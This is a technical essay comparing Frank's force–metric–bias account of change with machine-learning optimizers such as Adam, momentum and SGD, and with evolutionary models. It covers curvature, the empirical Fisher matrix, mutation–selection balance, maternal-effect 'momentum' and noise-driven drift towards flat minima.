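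The pure power law with α = ½ fits Adam only while noise dominates. Vanchurin's version with ε can also level off when the noise is small, but ε sets that level, whereas Adam's level depends on the size of the gradient. The Bayesian rule fits Adam worse on this test, since Adam's scale changes with the batch size even when the curvature does not. Sign descent matches both columns but doesn't explain momentum.

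The FMB law allows the metric to double, halve or stay the same from one batch size to another. This remains true if M may not depend on the current gradient, a restriction that rules out sign descent and Muon. For populations, the law allows any relation between the variation among individuals and the fluctuations over time, while Vanchurin's power law permits only one family of curves. The Bayesian rule also restricts where the metric can end up, because the covariance of q stops changing only when it equals the inverse of the average curvature.

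## Whether the metric measures inverse curvature

The FMB law would be more informative if M measured the same quantity wherever it appeared. Frank writes that the metric "typically" expresses inverse curvature, which makes steps long where a surface is nearly straight and short where it bends sharply. On this basis he treats the Lande equation and Newton's method as analogous, and describes Adam as the same structure with momentum added. One exception can't refute a claim about what is typical, but the comparison depends most on Adam and natural selection, so it matters whether they fit.

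### What the optimality argument assumes

Frank's trade-off between gain and distance makes Mf the best step when the penalty for a step Δθ is ½ΔθᵀM⁻¹Δθ. This holds for any positive-definite M, so it can't show what M measures.

Inverse curvature enters through the choice of cost. To second order, a step changes performance by

ΔU ≈ f·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H is the Hessian of U. Near a peak the surface bends downwards, so the last term is negative and acts as a cost. Setting M⁻¹ = −H gives the best step as (−H)⁻¹f, which is Newton's method.

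Inverse curvature is the best metric if the surface is close to quadratic over the length of the step and bends downwards in every direction, and if nothing else penalizes movement. An engineer can aim for that metric, but a population's covariance comes from its history, and nothing in the argument implies that it should match the surface's inverse curvature.

### Two kinds of curvature

The word "curvature" can refer to the performance surface or to the distribution of traits. For a Gaussian population with covariance M, the logarithm of the density is

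constant − ½(θ − θ̄)ᵀM⁻¹(θ − θ̄)

and its matrix of second derivatives is −M⁻¹. A covariance is therefore exactly the inverse curvature of the log density, but this only restates how spread out the population is. Even that much depends on the Gaussian shape. A uniform distribution has a perfectly flat log density and still has a finite variance.

Frank's introduction mentions both kinds, giving a lack of genetic variation as an example of a constraint on movement. Later he conflates them, as in "High variance and a straight surface augment the force." High variance and a straight surface need not occur together. The earlier Gaussian population has variance 0.5 and fitness proportional to e^(0.2θ). Its log fitness is a straight line, so the curvature is zero and Newton's method gives no finite step. The population mean still moves by 0.1, which is the variance times the slope of 0.2.

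The two curvatures coincide when some process fits the distribution to the surface. If the density is proportional to e^U and U is quadratic with a single peak, the distribution is Gaussian with covariance (−H)⁻¹. Frank uses a distribution of this kind to define a Fisher matrix for a single parameter vector, and that matrix then equals the average curvature of U.

The evolution strategy CMA-ES approaches the same match by trial and error. It draws candidates from a Gaussian, ranks them, moves the mean towards the best ones, and blends their variation into the covariance for the next round. Good candidates are more spread out in directions where performance falls more slowly. As Frank notes, the covariance typically converges to an approximation of local inverse curvature.

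Selection without mutation does something similar, at a price. Suppose a Gaussian population has variance V and fitness is e^(−½hθ²), so h is the curvature of log fitness. Multiplying the density by the fitness adds their curvatures:

1/V′ = 1/V + h

Suppose the variance V starts at 1 in two directions with curvatures 100 and 1. The variances are 1/101 and 1/2 after one generation, and 1/1001 and 1/11 after ten. The ratio of the second to the first rises from 1 to about 50 and then 91, and it approaches 100, the ratio of the inverse curvatures. Both variances also shrink towards zero, so the population loses its ability to respond to selection.

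### A surface with one steep direction

Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which is easy to confuse with curvature. Consider the surface

U = −½(100x² + y²)

The loss 50x² + y²/2 has curvature 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, so its inverse curvature is (0.01, 1) everywhere. Its gradient components have sizes 100|x| and |y|. At the point (1, 1), the reciprocals of these sizes are (0.01, 1), which equal the inverse curvature. At (0.1, 1), the reciprocals are (0.1, 1), but the inverse curvature is still (0.01, 1).

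On this surface, the gradient is curvature times distance from the peak, so dividing by the gradient also divides by the distance. The agreement at (1, 1) occurs only because both distances are 1. From (0.1, 1), Newton's method goes straight to the peak, while Adam with averaging off and η = 0.1 moves 0.1 along each axis, to (0, 0.9). With averaging on, the metric also depends on gradients from many earlier points, but it still tracks gradient size.

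Frank accepts this in his discussion of Adam, where he writes that its metric combines the size of the gradient with the noise in it, "instead of inverse curvature". Because Adam is so widely used, this is a large exception to a claim about what is typical. The noise could still link the metric to curvature, because in some models gradients vary most in the directions where the surface bends most.

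### Squared gradients and the Fisher matrix

Kingma and Ba described Adam's v as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For common losses, the Fisher matrix is a well-founded approximation to the curvature of the loss, so their description suggests that Adam measures curvature.

The Fisher matrix averages squared gradients over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Adam computes its gradients from the labels, the correct answers in the training data. Researchers call the matrix of squared gradients computed from labels the empirical Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that using labels instead of sampled outputs makes the matrix considerably less useful as a measure of curvature.

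Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed what goes wrong. With squared error, let f be the model's prediction for one example and r the error of that prediction. Then

Fisher = Σ∇f∇fᵀ

empirical Fisher = Σr²∇f∇fᵀ

Suppose the predictions for two examples each depend on a different parameter, with slope 1, and the errors are 3 and 0.1. The Fisher matrix has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, which is also the curvature if the model is linear. The empirical Fisher has 9 and 0.01, so it makes one direction look 900 times more curved than the other, although they are equally curved. If the model fits every example perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero while the curvature is still 1.

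The two matrices agree at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data. Kunstner and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely in practice, and good accuracy doesn't show that they hold. In their logistic-regression examples, models that could not represent the true distribution classified at least 85% of cases correctly, while the one that could classified 73% correctly. On a dataset of Boston house prices, dividing by the empirical Fisher sometimes gave a direction nearly opposite to the natural gradient.

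Adam also takes a square root, which the natural gradient does not. The square root keeps the step from growing as the gradient shrinks. For a single parameter with gradient 0.01, dividing by the squared gradient gives a step of 100, while dividing by its square root gives 1. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the square root also moves Adam further from the natural gradient and closer to sign descent. They suggest that squared gradients help by measuring noise. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) instead presents Adam, square root included, as a relaxed form of natural gradient descent.

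Later work has not settled on one interpretation. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes accumulated squared gradients as an estimate of curvature for each parameter, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes using the averages that Adam already stores to approximate the Fisher matrix. *Obliviate* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of particular data from recommender systems, explicitly assumes that curvature is proportional to the root mean square of the gradient for most parameters.

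If that assumption were true, Adam's scaling would be inverse curvature up to a constant. On the surface above, with exact gradients, the assumption holds at (1, 1) but is wrong by a factor of 10 at (0.1, 1).

### Curvature in the noise

In at least one case with noisy gradients, Adam's metric follows the square root of curvature. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression with Gaussian inputs and one training example per step, and proves that the average squared gradient lies between 2 and 6 times the loss multiplied by the curvature. The loss is the same for every parameter, so √v is proportional to the square root of curvature to within a factor of √3.

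The surface above can serve as an example. Let x and y be the errors in two regression coefficients, whose inputs are independent with variances 100 and 1, and let the labels contain no noise. The loss L is then ½(100x² + y²). For a parameter with curvature h and average gradient g, the average squared gradient is

v = 2Lh + 2g²

The table gives M for y divided by M for x, assuming that v has settled at its average for each point.

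| Position | Inverse curvature | Square root of inverse curvature | Adam, exact gradients | Adam, one example per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100 | 10 | 100 | 17.1 |
| (0.1, 1) | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| (0.01, 1) | 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.9 |

The ratio changes by a factor of 100 as x approaches its best value when the gradients are exact, but stays within a factor of √3 of 10 when they come from single examples. Random errors in the labels would bring it closer to 10, since they add the same multiple of h to each v.

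Liu and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial tasks and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. At small batch sizes, Adam closely tracked a method that divides by the square root of curvature. They hypothesize that this extends to large-scale training, because noise tends to outweigh the average gradient as training goes on. The hypothesis is less likely to hold with large batches, which average the noise away, and the DeepSeek run described earlier used very large batches.

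The square root may not be a defect. In the same regression setting, Liu and colleagues derive a bound in which the number of steps grows with the ratio of the sum of the rescaled curvatures to the smallest. For curvatures of 100 and 1, this ratio is 101 without rescaling, 11 with the square root and 2 with full inverse curvature. Full inverse curvature gives the best bound, but the square root achieves most of the reduction.

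That ranking assumes the metric is aligned with the main directions of the surface, whereas Adam rescales each parameter separately. Liu and colleagues construct a case with d parameters whose inputs always move together and d more whose inputs are independent. Every parameter has curvature 1 on its own, but the shared direction of the first group has curvature d. Dividing by each parameter's own curvature therefore changes nothing and is as slow as gradient descent. Adam was much faster in a 100-dimensional test of this kind with exact gradients, even though it also rescales each parameter separately.

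A smaller set of tests is less informative than it looks. Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, compared the two methods on three regression problems and a 692-parameter network. The natural gradient converged in 17 to 44 steps on the regression problems, where Adam needed from about 600 to more than 2,000. Adam reached the lowest final loss on the network. Paka-Hegde also reports that Adam drifted far from the natural gradient, on a measure that rose to about 1,000:

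√(ΔθᵀFΔθ)/|Δθ·∇L|

But for an exact natural-gradient step this equals 1/√(∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L), which grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so a rise late in training is not evidence of drift. The step counts are some evidence that exact curvature helps on simple surfaces, though the learning rates were chosen for stability rather than speed.

### Curvature from oscillation

Explaining Adam's success in the 100-dimensional test requires looking at more than one step. In the earlier example, U = −½(100x² + y²), with Adam's averaging switched off and η = 0.02, each coordinate moves by 0.02 per step until it crosses the peak, then bounces back and forth. If both coordinates bounce evenly between 0.01 and −0.01, the gradient has size 1 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction. Adam's metric is then 0.02/1 = 0.02 in x and 0.02/0.01 = 2 in y, which is exactly twice the inverse curvature in both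 directions.

Liu and colleagues call this effect auto-tuning. It relies on the optimizer overshooting, and further progress requires a smaller learning rate. They expect it with large batches, because noise determines v when batches are small.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, studied a related effect in practical networks trained with exact gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. Above that value, the parameters oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction. On a quadratic surface they would diverge, but in a network the oscillations reduce the curvature. In one image-recognition network trained with η = 0.01, the curvature reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900 and then stayed near it.

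At that stage M = η is about twice the inverse curvature in the sharpest direction, although gradient descent does not compute curvature. The metric stays fixed, and the network moves to a region whose curvature matches it. In Frank's optimality argument, by contrast, the surface is given and the metric is chosen to suit it.

Cohen and colleagues find that in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, oscillation both adapts the step sizes to the local curvature and steers the network towards regions of lower curvature, where larger steps are possible. They derive their equations informally, but the equations accurately predicted the smoothed course of training on a variety of networks. An equivalent theory for minibatch training remains an open problem.

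So Adam's metric can match inverse curvature, its square root or neither, depending on the noise and the stage of training.

### Variation under mutation and selection

Mutation complicates the relationship in populations too. Suppose that in every generation selection acts with curvature h, as before, and mutation then adds variance m. The variance stops changing when selection removes as much as mutation adds:

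hV²/(1 + hV) = m

If selection is weak, hV is small and the solution is close to

V = √(m/h)

Biologists call this balance the Kimura–Lande equilibrium, after Motoo Kimura and Russell Lande, whose models also allow for many genes and sexual reproduction. If mutation adds the same variance in every direction, the equilibrium variance is proportional to the square root of inverse curvature. With m = 0.0001 and curvatures of 100 and 1, the variances are about 0.001 and 0.01, a ratio of 10. If variance were proportional to inverse curvature itself, the ratio would be 100.

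The square root depends on mutations being small compared with the variation already present. Suppose instead that they are rare and large, each shifting a trait by a. Such a mutation lowers log fitness by ½ha². If it arises at rate u, selection holds it at a frequency of about 2u/(ha²), so it contributes about 2u/h to the variance. The variance is then proportional to inverse curvature itself. Biologists call this the house-of-cards approximation.

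In both cases the covariance depends on the supply of mutations as well as the surface. If mutation added 100 times more variance in the steep direction than in the flat one, the Kimura–Lande variances would be equal, and the covariance would not reflect the difference in curvature.

Vanchurin's geometric theory leads to the same two exponents. For a population whose covariance has stopped changing, he derives that the Hessian of log fitness equals −κ/2, where κ is the noise covariance. Combining this with his power law g ∝ κ^α and his identification of covariance with g⁻¹ gives

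covariance ∝ (−H)^(−α)

This consequence, which he does not state, gives α a more concrete meaning. An exponent of 1 makes the covariance proportional to inverse curvature, and an exponent of ½ makes it proportional to its square root. In his theory, α = ½ also requires random changes of equal size in every direction, the same condition that the Kimura–Lande result placed on mutation.

The measurements that Vanchurin cites can't distinguish these possibilities. When directions are ranked from most to least variable, their genetic variances fall off as a power law with exponents between 1 and 2. Variation is therefore very uneven across directions, but the measurements don't show whether it is low in the directions where fitness curves most.

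A direct test needs both the genetic covariance and the fitness surface for the same traits. The population should also be near a stable peak, because the equilibrium results assume one.

### Two square roots compared

A population's covariance and Adam's metric are both proportional to the square root of inverse curvature under the right assumptions. For Adam, noise must dominate the gradient, and the noise variance must be proportional to curvature. For a population, selection must be weak, mutations must be small and equally variable in every direction, and the variance must have reached equilibrium. Under these assumptions, making one direction four times more curved halves M in that direction in both systems.

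This likeness is closer than the one the law itself provides, but it seems to depend too much on its conditions to support a general claim. The square roots also have different origins, since Kingma and Ba put one into Adam's formula and the other comes from solving an equation in V².

A population's equilibrium variance and Adam's metric change in opposite directions when randomness increases. If mutation adds four times as much variance, the equilibrium variance doubles, and the population responds twice as strongly when the peak moves. If the noise variance of the gradients quadruples at the same curvature, √v doubles and Adam's metric halves.

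## Whether momentum is a bias, and what it does to selection

Momentum sits awkwardly in the bias term, which is meant for change that the force does not produce, because momentum consists entirely of earlier forces. Expanding mₜ₋₁, then mₜ₋₂ and so on, gives

mₜ₋₁ = (1 − u)(gₜ₋₁ + ugₜ₋₂ + u²gₜ₋₃ + …)

and the whole step, in Frank's uphill convention, is

Δθₜ = η(1 − u)(gₜ + ugₜ₋₁ + u²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Only the first term in the bracket counts as force. With u = 0.9, a gradient g moves the parameter by 0.1ηg on the step when it is computed and by another 0.9ηg over the following steps. Under a constant gradient, bias therefore makes up nine-tenths of each step, as in the earlier Adam example.

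### How the split depends on the step

That share also depends on how much training we count as one step. Suppose we look at the parameters only after every n updates and treat everything in between as a single change. Gradients from inside the block are then current, and only the average stored before the block began is left over from the past. Under a constant gradient, the stored average supplies a share u(1 − uⁿ)/(n(1 − u)) of the movement. For u = 0.9:

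| Updates counted as one step | Share due to earlier gradients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |

Someone who compares checkpoints saved 1,000 updates apart would hardly notice momentum as a separate term.

A change of variable removes it altogether. Define

yₜ = θₜ + ηumₜ₋₁/(1 − u)

which is where the parameter would end up if every gradient from now on were zero. Substituting the momentum rule gives yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηgₜ, so y moves by plain gradient steps with no bias. The only catch is that gₜ is the slope at θₜ and not at yₜ. Frank himself leans towards this reading in one place. In his overview of algorithms, he writes that Adam's average of past gradients "augments the local force".

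The best defence of calling momentum a bias is that, given the present parameters and the stored average, the term ηumₜ₋₁ moves the parameter by the same amount on the next step whatever the present slope is. Suppose the slope has been +1 for a long time, then becomes −1 and stays there. With u = 0.9, the new average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the parameter keeps moving in the old direction. It reverses only on the seventh step. No positive-definite metric M acting on the current slope f could produce the first six steps, since Mf always points at least partly uphill.

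Calling momentum a bias seems fair when predicting one update from the current state, but misleading when asking what caused a long stretch of progress.

### Natural selection with a memory

The clearest transfer from optimizers to selection equations comes from Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*. They start from the replicator equation, which describes selection among types that breed true: each type's share qᵢ changes by qᵢ(wᵢ − 1), where wᵢ is its relative fitness. They then add a memory zᵢ of earlier changes:

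zᵢ′ = uzᵢ + qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

qᵢ′ = qᵢ + ηzᵢ′

This is ordinary (Polyak) momentum. Nesterov momentum instead computes the selection term at q + uz, the point to which the memory is already moving the population. Setting u = 0 and η = 1 recovers normal selection.

The three types from earlier have trait values 1, 2 and 3 and fitnesses 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. With u = 0.5 and η = 1, momentum has no effect in the first generation, because there is no earlier change to carry forward, and the shares become 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. In the second generation, ordinary selection would raise the third type's share to 0.353 and the mean trait to 2.196. With momentum, they rise to 0.378 and 2.246.

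The extra 0.05 is momentum, but it is not bias in the Price equation. Fitness in that equation means actual growth, whatever its cause, and each type's trait value stays fixed, so the entire change falls into the covariance term. In Frank's law, a memory of past selection is therefore part of the force term when it acts on frequencies, and part of the bias term when an optimizer stores it as a running average.

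The example also shows that the model can produce impossible, negative shares. In the fifth generation, the memory reduces the share of the least fit type to −0.013. Ordinary selection can't do this, because the loss shrinks as the type becomes rare, whereas the memory still contains losses from when it was common. Small learning rates make negative shares less likely, and Harper and Safyan mostly use them.

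### The convergence proof

Their proof concerns populations with an evolutionarily stable state, a mixture of types q̂ that selection restores after a small disturbance. In any nearby population, the stable mixture would have higher average fitness than the population itself. The distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σq̂ᵢ log(q̂ᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero only at the stable state. If D keeps falling, the population must be converging, and a quantity used in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Without momentum and with very small steps, D changes at a rate equal to the population's mean fitness minus the mean fitness of the stable mixture. By the definition of the stable state, that difference is negative. The argument works even when selection is not climbing any fixed surface.

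With momentum and small steps, the memory settles at qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/(1 − u). The shares then follow the same path as without momentum, but 1/(1 − u) times faster, and D falls faster by the same factor. With u = 0.9, the population should come within a given distance of the stable state in a tenth of the time.

For steps of finite size, Harper and Safyan can prove convergence only for small enough u, because the memory adds a term to the change in D that may increase D. In their simulations on one landscape with η = 0.01, a run with u = 0.9 did not converge, although the run without momentum did. Reducing η to 0.001 restored convergence. On another landscape, D stopped falling steadily under Polyak momentum as u approached 1, but still fell throughout under Nesterov momentum.

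Their numerical check agreed well with the predicted speed-up. For three types that each do better when rare, and with small learning rates, convergence under Polyak momentum took close to 1 − u times as many steps as without it. Nesterov momentum also shortened the time, but by a different factor, probably because the look-ahead in their formula is uz, while the memory moves the population by only ηuz. The look-ahead therefore stays large however small the learning rate is.

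The speed-up in the small-step limit may not come from momentum itself. Their memory adds up past changes, and the speed-up would vanish if it averaged them, as Frank's version does. They make nearly the same point in a footnote, where they note that the faster equation also follows from rescaling the Fisher metric. In Frank's notation, that means multiplying M by 1/(1 − u), which makes part of the metric what he calls a bias in an optimizer.

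Momentum's distinctive benefit appears when steps are larger and curvature differs between directions. On the earlier surface with curvatures of 100 and 1, well-tuned gradient descent takes about 230 steps to cut the error by a factor of 100, while well-tuned momentum takes about 23. Gradient descent cannot match this with any single learning rate, and Harper and Safyan's rule of 1 − u does not describe the speedup.

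### Rock, paper, scissors

Their most interesting result concerns the rock-paper-scissors game, in which each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so each becomes common in turn. Under the continuous replicator equation, the population cycles around the equal mixture forever, and D stays constant. In the small-step limit, momentum changes only the speed of the cycle.

With η = 1/200 and u = 0.65, both kinds of momentum broke the cycle. Polyak momentum moved the population slowly outwards, towards the loss of some types, because the memory of earlier movement kept it from turning sharply enough. Nesterov momentum moved it inwards to the equal mixture, because the look-ahead made it turn sooner.

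Finite steps cause part of the outward drift even without momentum. Near the centre, a linear approximation gives an outward drift of about 0.9% per cycle without momentum and about 13% with Polyak momentum at these settings. Even so, momentum affects selection in a way that a larger metric could not in the continuous equation, where rescaling M leaves every orbit unchanged.

All of these results come from theory and simulation. Harper and Safyan suggest that epigenetic marks, immunity or culture might supply a memory lasting a few generations, and that faster convergence might help explain why such mechanisms evolved. This would require the mechanisms to carry over past changes in roughly the way z does.

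### Inheritance from mothers

A biological candidate for momentum dates from 1989, when Mark Kirkpatrick and Russell Lande published a model of maternal inheritance, in which a mother's traits affect her offspring other than through genes, for example through the food or care she provides. Their follow-up paper, *Selection response in traits with maternal inheritance* (Lande and Kirkpatrick, 1990), concluded that the resulting time lags "create a form of evolutionary momentum". A population can keep evolving after selection has stopped, and can even evolve against the direction of selection for a while.

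The simplest case is a trait that affects itself, as when large mothers raise large daughters. Hoyle, Ezard and Kuijper (2026), in *How to Account for Past Selection When Maternal Effects Are Cascading*, write an individual's trait as

zₜ = aₜ + mz*ₜ₋₁ + eₜ

leaving aside direct responses to the environment. Here a is the genetic part, e is chance, z* is the trait of a mother who came through selection, and m is the strength of the maternal effect. Selection with gradient f changes the mean of a by Cf and shifts the mean of the selected mothers by Pf, where C is the covariance of a with the trait and P is the trait's variance. Subtracting one generation's mean from the next gives a recursion to set beside the momentum update:

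Δz̄ₜ = (C + mP)fₜ + mΔz̄ₜ₋₁ − mPfₜ₋₁

Δθₜ = η(1 − u)gₜ + uΔθₜ₋₁

The first two terms of the maternal recursion match terms in the optimizer. C + mP multiplies the current slope, as η(1 − u) does, and m carries over part of the previous change, as u does. The last term has no counterpart. It arises because selected mothers are large partly by luck. Their daughters benefit from that size but do not inherit the luck genetically, so part of the gain fades.

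The table follows one generation of selection with f = 0.2, when genes and chance each have variance 0.5. The learning rate in the momentum column gives the same first step as m = 0.4.

| Generation | Momentum, u = 0.4 | Maternal effect, m = 0.4 | Maternal effect, m = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with selection | +0.244 | +0.244 | +0.004 |
| 2 | +0.098 | −0.021 | +0.078 |
| 3 | +0.039 | −0.009 | −0.031 |
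| 4 | +0.016 | −0.003 | +0.012 |
| Eventual total | +0.407 | +0.208 | +0.060 |

With the same memory coefficient and the same first step, the optimizer continues in the same direction, while the population moves back. With m = 0.4, this trait would keep increasing only if the genetic variance were more than four times the chance variance. When m is negative, most of the response arrives after selection has stopped, but it then swings back and forth. Without any maternal effect, the response would be 0.100, all in the first generation.

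Sustained selection brings the two closer. The mean then changes at a steady rate of Cf/(1 − m), which contains the same factor as Harper and Safyan's result. But C itself grows with m, because a daughter's genes are correlated with her mother's trait. Compared with a trait that has no maternal effect, the rate is larger by a factor of

2/((2 − m)(1 − m))

or about 2.1 when m = 0.4.

### What to credit to past selection

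In the population version of Frank's law, M is P, so the force in the first generation of the m = 0.4 example contributes 1.488 × 0.2 = 0.298. The actual change is 0.244, which leaves a bias of −0.054. All later changes are also bias. Maternal memory therefore falls into the second Price term, but at first it is mixed with the effect of chance differences not being passed on.

Biologists can move it out of that term by tracking more variables. *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance* (Day and Bonduriansky, 2011) gives the genetic and nongenetic parts of an individual separate Price equations, each with its own selection term and its own terms for change in transmission. Selection on the nongenetic part then appears in a selection term, and it can also change the genes if the two parts are correlated. As with the variable y above, whether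 memory counts as bias depends on which quantities the description includes.

Specialists have had trouble with this accounting too. Hoyle and colleagues' earlier models treated each individual's history as fixed while selection acted on the current generation. They now argue that selection also changes which ancestors the population descends from, and so which past traits it still carries. A mother shares only half the relevant genetic variance with her daughter, and their old method overstated her influence on the speed of genetic change by a factor of two. With m = 0.4, the multiplier on that speed falls from 1.4 to about 1.2. When they repeated their analyses, the numbers changed slightly and the main conclusions mostly held.

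Hoyle and Ezard (2012), in *The benefits of maternal effects in novel and in stable environments*, simulated a sudden environmental change and found that memory, in the form of a maternal effect of m = 0.45, sped up adaptation. Above about m = 0.48, the population overshot the new optimum and oscillated. An optimizer with too much momentum behaves similarly, but in the simulation the oscillation came mainly from the trait's direct response to the environment.

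In a stable but noisy environment, mean fitness was highest when m was zero or negative, because a positive m spreads individuals more widely around the optimum. An optimizer with a single parameter vector does not have this disadvantage. Faster convergence alone is therefore a poor reason to expect evolution to favour a positive m. Hoyle and Ezard also list negative estimates of m from collared flycatchers, mice, springtails, a herb and red squirrels, whereas engineers nearly always choose a positive u.

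### Evidence from animals and plants

The most direct evidence comes from red squirrels in the Yukon. In *Maternal effects and the response to selection in red squirrels*, McAdam and Boutin used 14 years of records to follow the growth rates of young squirrels in 12 cohorts. They corrected for good and bad years by comparing litters the same mother raised in different years. They regressed each cohort's response on the strength of selection in its own generation and in the previous one.

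The coefficients for current selection (0.556 ± 0.169) and previous selection (0.684 ± 0.306) were both positive. The coefficient for previous selection is the evidence for momentum, and its p-value was 0.052. Leaving out three early cohorts with incomplete records of previous selection raised this coefficient to 0.893 ± 0.324, with p = 0.03. The result is suggestive, but 12 cohorts is a small sample.

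The estimates also do not look much like an optimizer's momentum, which always gives an old gradient less weight than a new one. Previous selection had the larger coefficient, though the errors are wide enough to allow the reverse. A two-trait version of the maternal model can produce that order, because selection on growth can change genes for maternal traits, and those genes affect growth only when the survivors become mothers.

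McAdam and Boutin fitted such a model with litter size as the only maternal trait. Squirrels from larger litters grew more slowly, so m was negative (−0.30), close to experimental estimates. The momentum was still positive, because genes for fast growth were associated with smaller litters. The model explained 57% of the variation in response, but its best estimate of the genetic correlation was −3.1, which is below the minimum possible value of −1. They take this impossible estimate as a sign that other maternal traits contribute.

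Estimates of how a mother's trait affects the same trait in her offspring are rarer. Pick, Postma and Tschirren (2019), in *The more you get, the more you give*, crossed lines of Japanese quail bred for large and small eggs. Daughters of a large-egg mother and a small-egg father laid larger eggs than daughters of the reverse cross, although both had a similar mix of genes. After separating out the genetic effect, they estimated a maternal coefficient of 0.217. In a Kirkpatrick–Lande model, this coefficient raised the long-run rate of egg-size evolution by 43%.

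The formula above gives the same figure, 2/(1.783 × 0.783) = 1.43. Harper and Safyan's factor alone would give 28%, and the correlation between maternal effects and genes accounts for the rest. However, the 43% is calculated from the estimated coefficient, and that rate of evolution has not been observed in the quail.

*Evolutionary and ecological processes influencing chemical defense variation*, a paper on the toxicity of a *Heliconius* butterfly, reports a similar coefficient of 0.261 but describes it as uncertain. It cites a prediction that such an effect could increase the cumulative response by up to 50%.

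Predictions of actual responses to selection have a mixed record. In *The contribution of maternal effects to selection response*, McGlothlin and Galloway (2013) selected American bellflowers for flowering time and found that models with maternal effects predicted the response much better than the standard breeder's equation, which multiplies selection by heritability.

In wild red deer, maternal effects did not explain why birth weight fails to change as expected from the selection on it. *Maternal effects do not resolve the paradox of stasis in birth weight* compares the Lande equation with a formula that adds maternal genetic effects. Both use only current selection, so the comparison is more about the size of the response than its timing. Testing for momentum requires a separate term for selection in the previous generation, as in the squirrel study.

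## What noise and weight decay do over many steps

An optimizer stores its momentum, so we can calculate how much of a later step comes from earlier ones. It keeps no such record for noise and weight decay, which affect later steps by moving the parameters to places where the force is different. Splitting a single step into its terms doesn't show this effect.

### A drift from noise with mean zero

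Take the performance function

U = −½a(y)x²

with a(y) positive. All points with x = 0 are equally good, so the surface has a level ridge, and a(y) is the curvature across the ridge at position y. The two slopes are

∂U/∂x = −a(y)x

∂U/∂y = −½a′(y)x²

Both are zero on the ridge, so an optimizer without noise stays where it is. Now suppose that noise makes x jitter around zero with variance s². Movements to the left and right cancel in the first slope but not in the second, which depends on x². The average force on y is

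−½a′(y)s²

and it points towards lower curvature. With a(y) = 1 + y², s² = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, y shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves about every 690 steps.

If the noise acts only on x, Frank's split assigns all the movement in y to the force term. But that movement requires both noise and a change in curvature, so y would not move without the noise.

The drift depends on the size of the noise, which may vary along the ridge, so knowing that the noise has mean zero is not enough to predict it. For small steps, s² is about ησ²/(2a), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise across the ridge. If σ² is proportional to the curvature a, with σ² = ca, then s² is ηc/2 everywhere and the force on y is −ηca′(y)/4. A larger batch reduces c and weakens the drift. If the noise vanishes on the ridge, there is no drift.

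### What minibatch noise favours

A ridge of U is a valley of the loss, and large networks often have such valleys. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) proves that in a valley of minima SGD lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Wu, Wang and Su (2022) showed in *The alignment property of SGD noise* that SGD can remain at a global minimum only if the curvature there is at most a constant times √(B/η), where B is the batch size. SGD escapes sharper minima exponentially fast. Quartering the batch size halves this limit on curvature.

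Minibatch noise vanishes at a solution that fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is zero there. The experiments in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from solutions with 100% training accuracy that did badly on new data, where ordinary minibatch training would have stayed. Flipping labels with probability 0.2 maintained the noise, and the networks moved to flatter solutions that generalized much better. From the worst starting point, their accuracy on new data came within 1% of a normal training run's.

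Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD has no preference for flatness as such. With small learning rates, it favours the solutions where minibatch gradients fluctuate least. For a well-trained model with squared error, each output contributes to both curvature and fluctuation, but the fluctuation weights each contribution by the noise in that output's labels. Consider two solutions that fit equally well:

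| Solution | Curvature from output 1 | Curvature from output 2 | Total curvature | Fluctuation, label variances 1 and 1 | Fluctuation, label variances 4 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12.75 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |

With equal label noise, SGD prefers A, the flatter solution. With unequal noise, it prefers B.

Xu and colleagues solve this problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is the same for all outputs. Their formula gives a solution about 25 times sharper than the flattest one in the simplest two-output case, when the network has very many layers and the noise's standard deviation differs a hundredfold between the outputs. When they switched a linear network to full-batch gradient descent, the drift towards sharper solutions stopped, so the noise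 was causing it. Unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. The theory covers small learning rates and does not explain the edge-of-stability behaviour described earlier.

The other terms of an update can change the effect of the noise too. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, replaced optimizers that have a memory with memoryless ones that follow nearly the same path on a slightly different loss. For SGD with momentum coefficient β, one of the terms that memory adds to the loss is

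ηβ/(2(1 − β²)) × tr Σ/B

where tr Σ is the total variance of the gradient across examples. This penalty on noisy regions disappears if either the momentum or the noise is zero.

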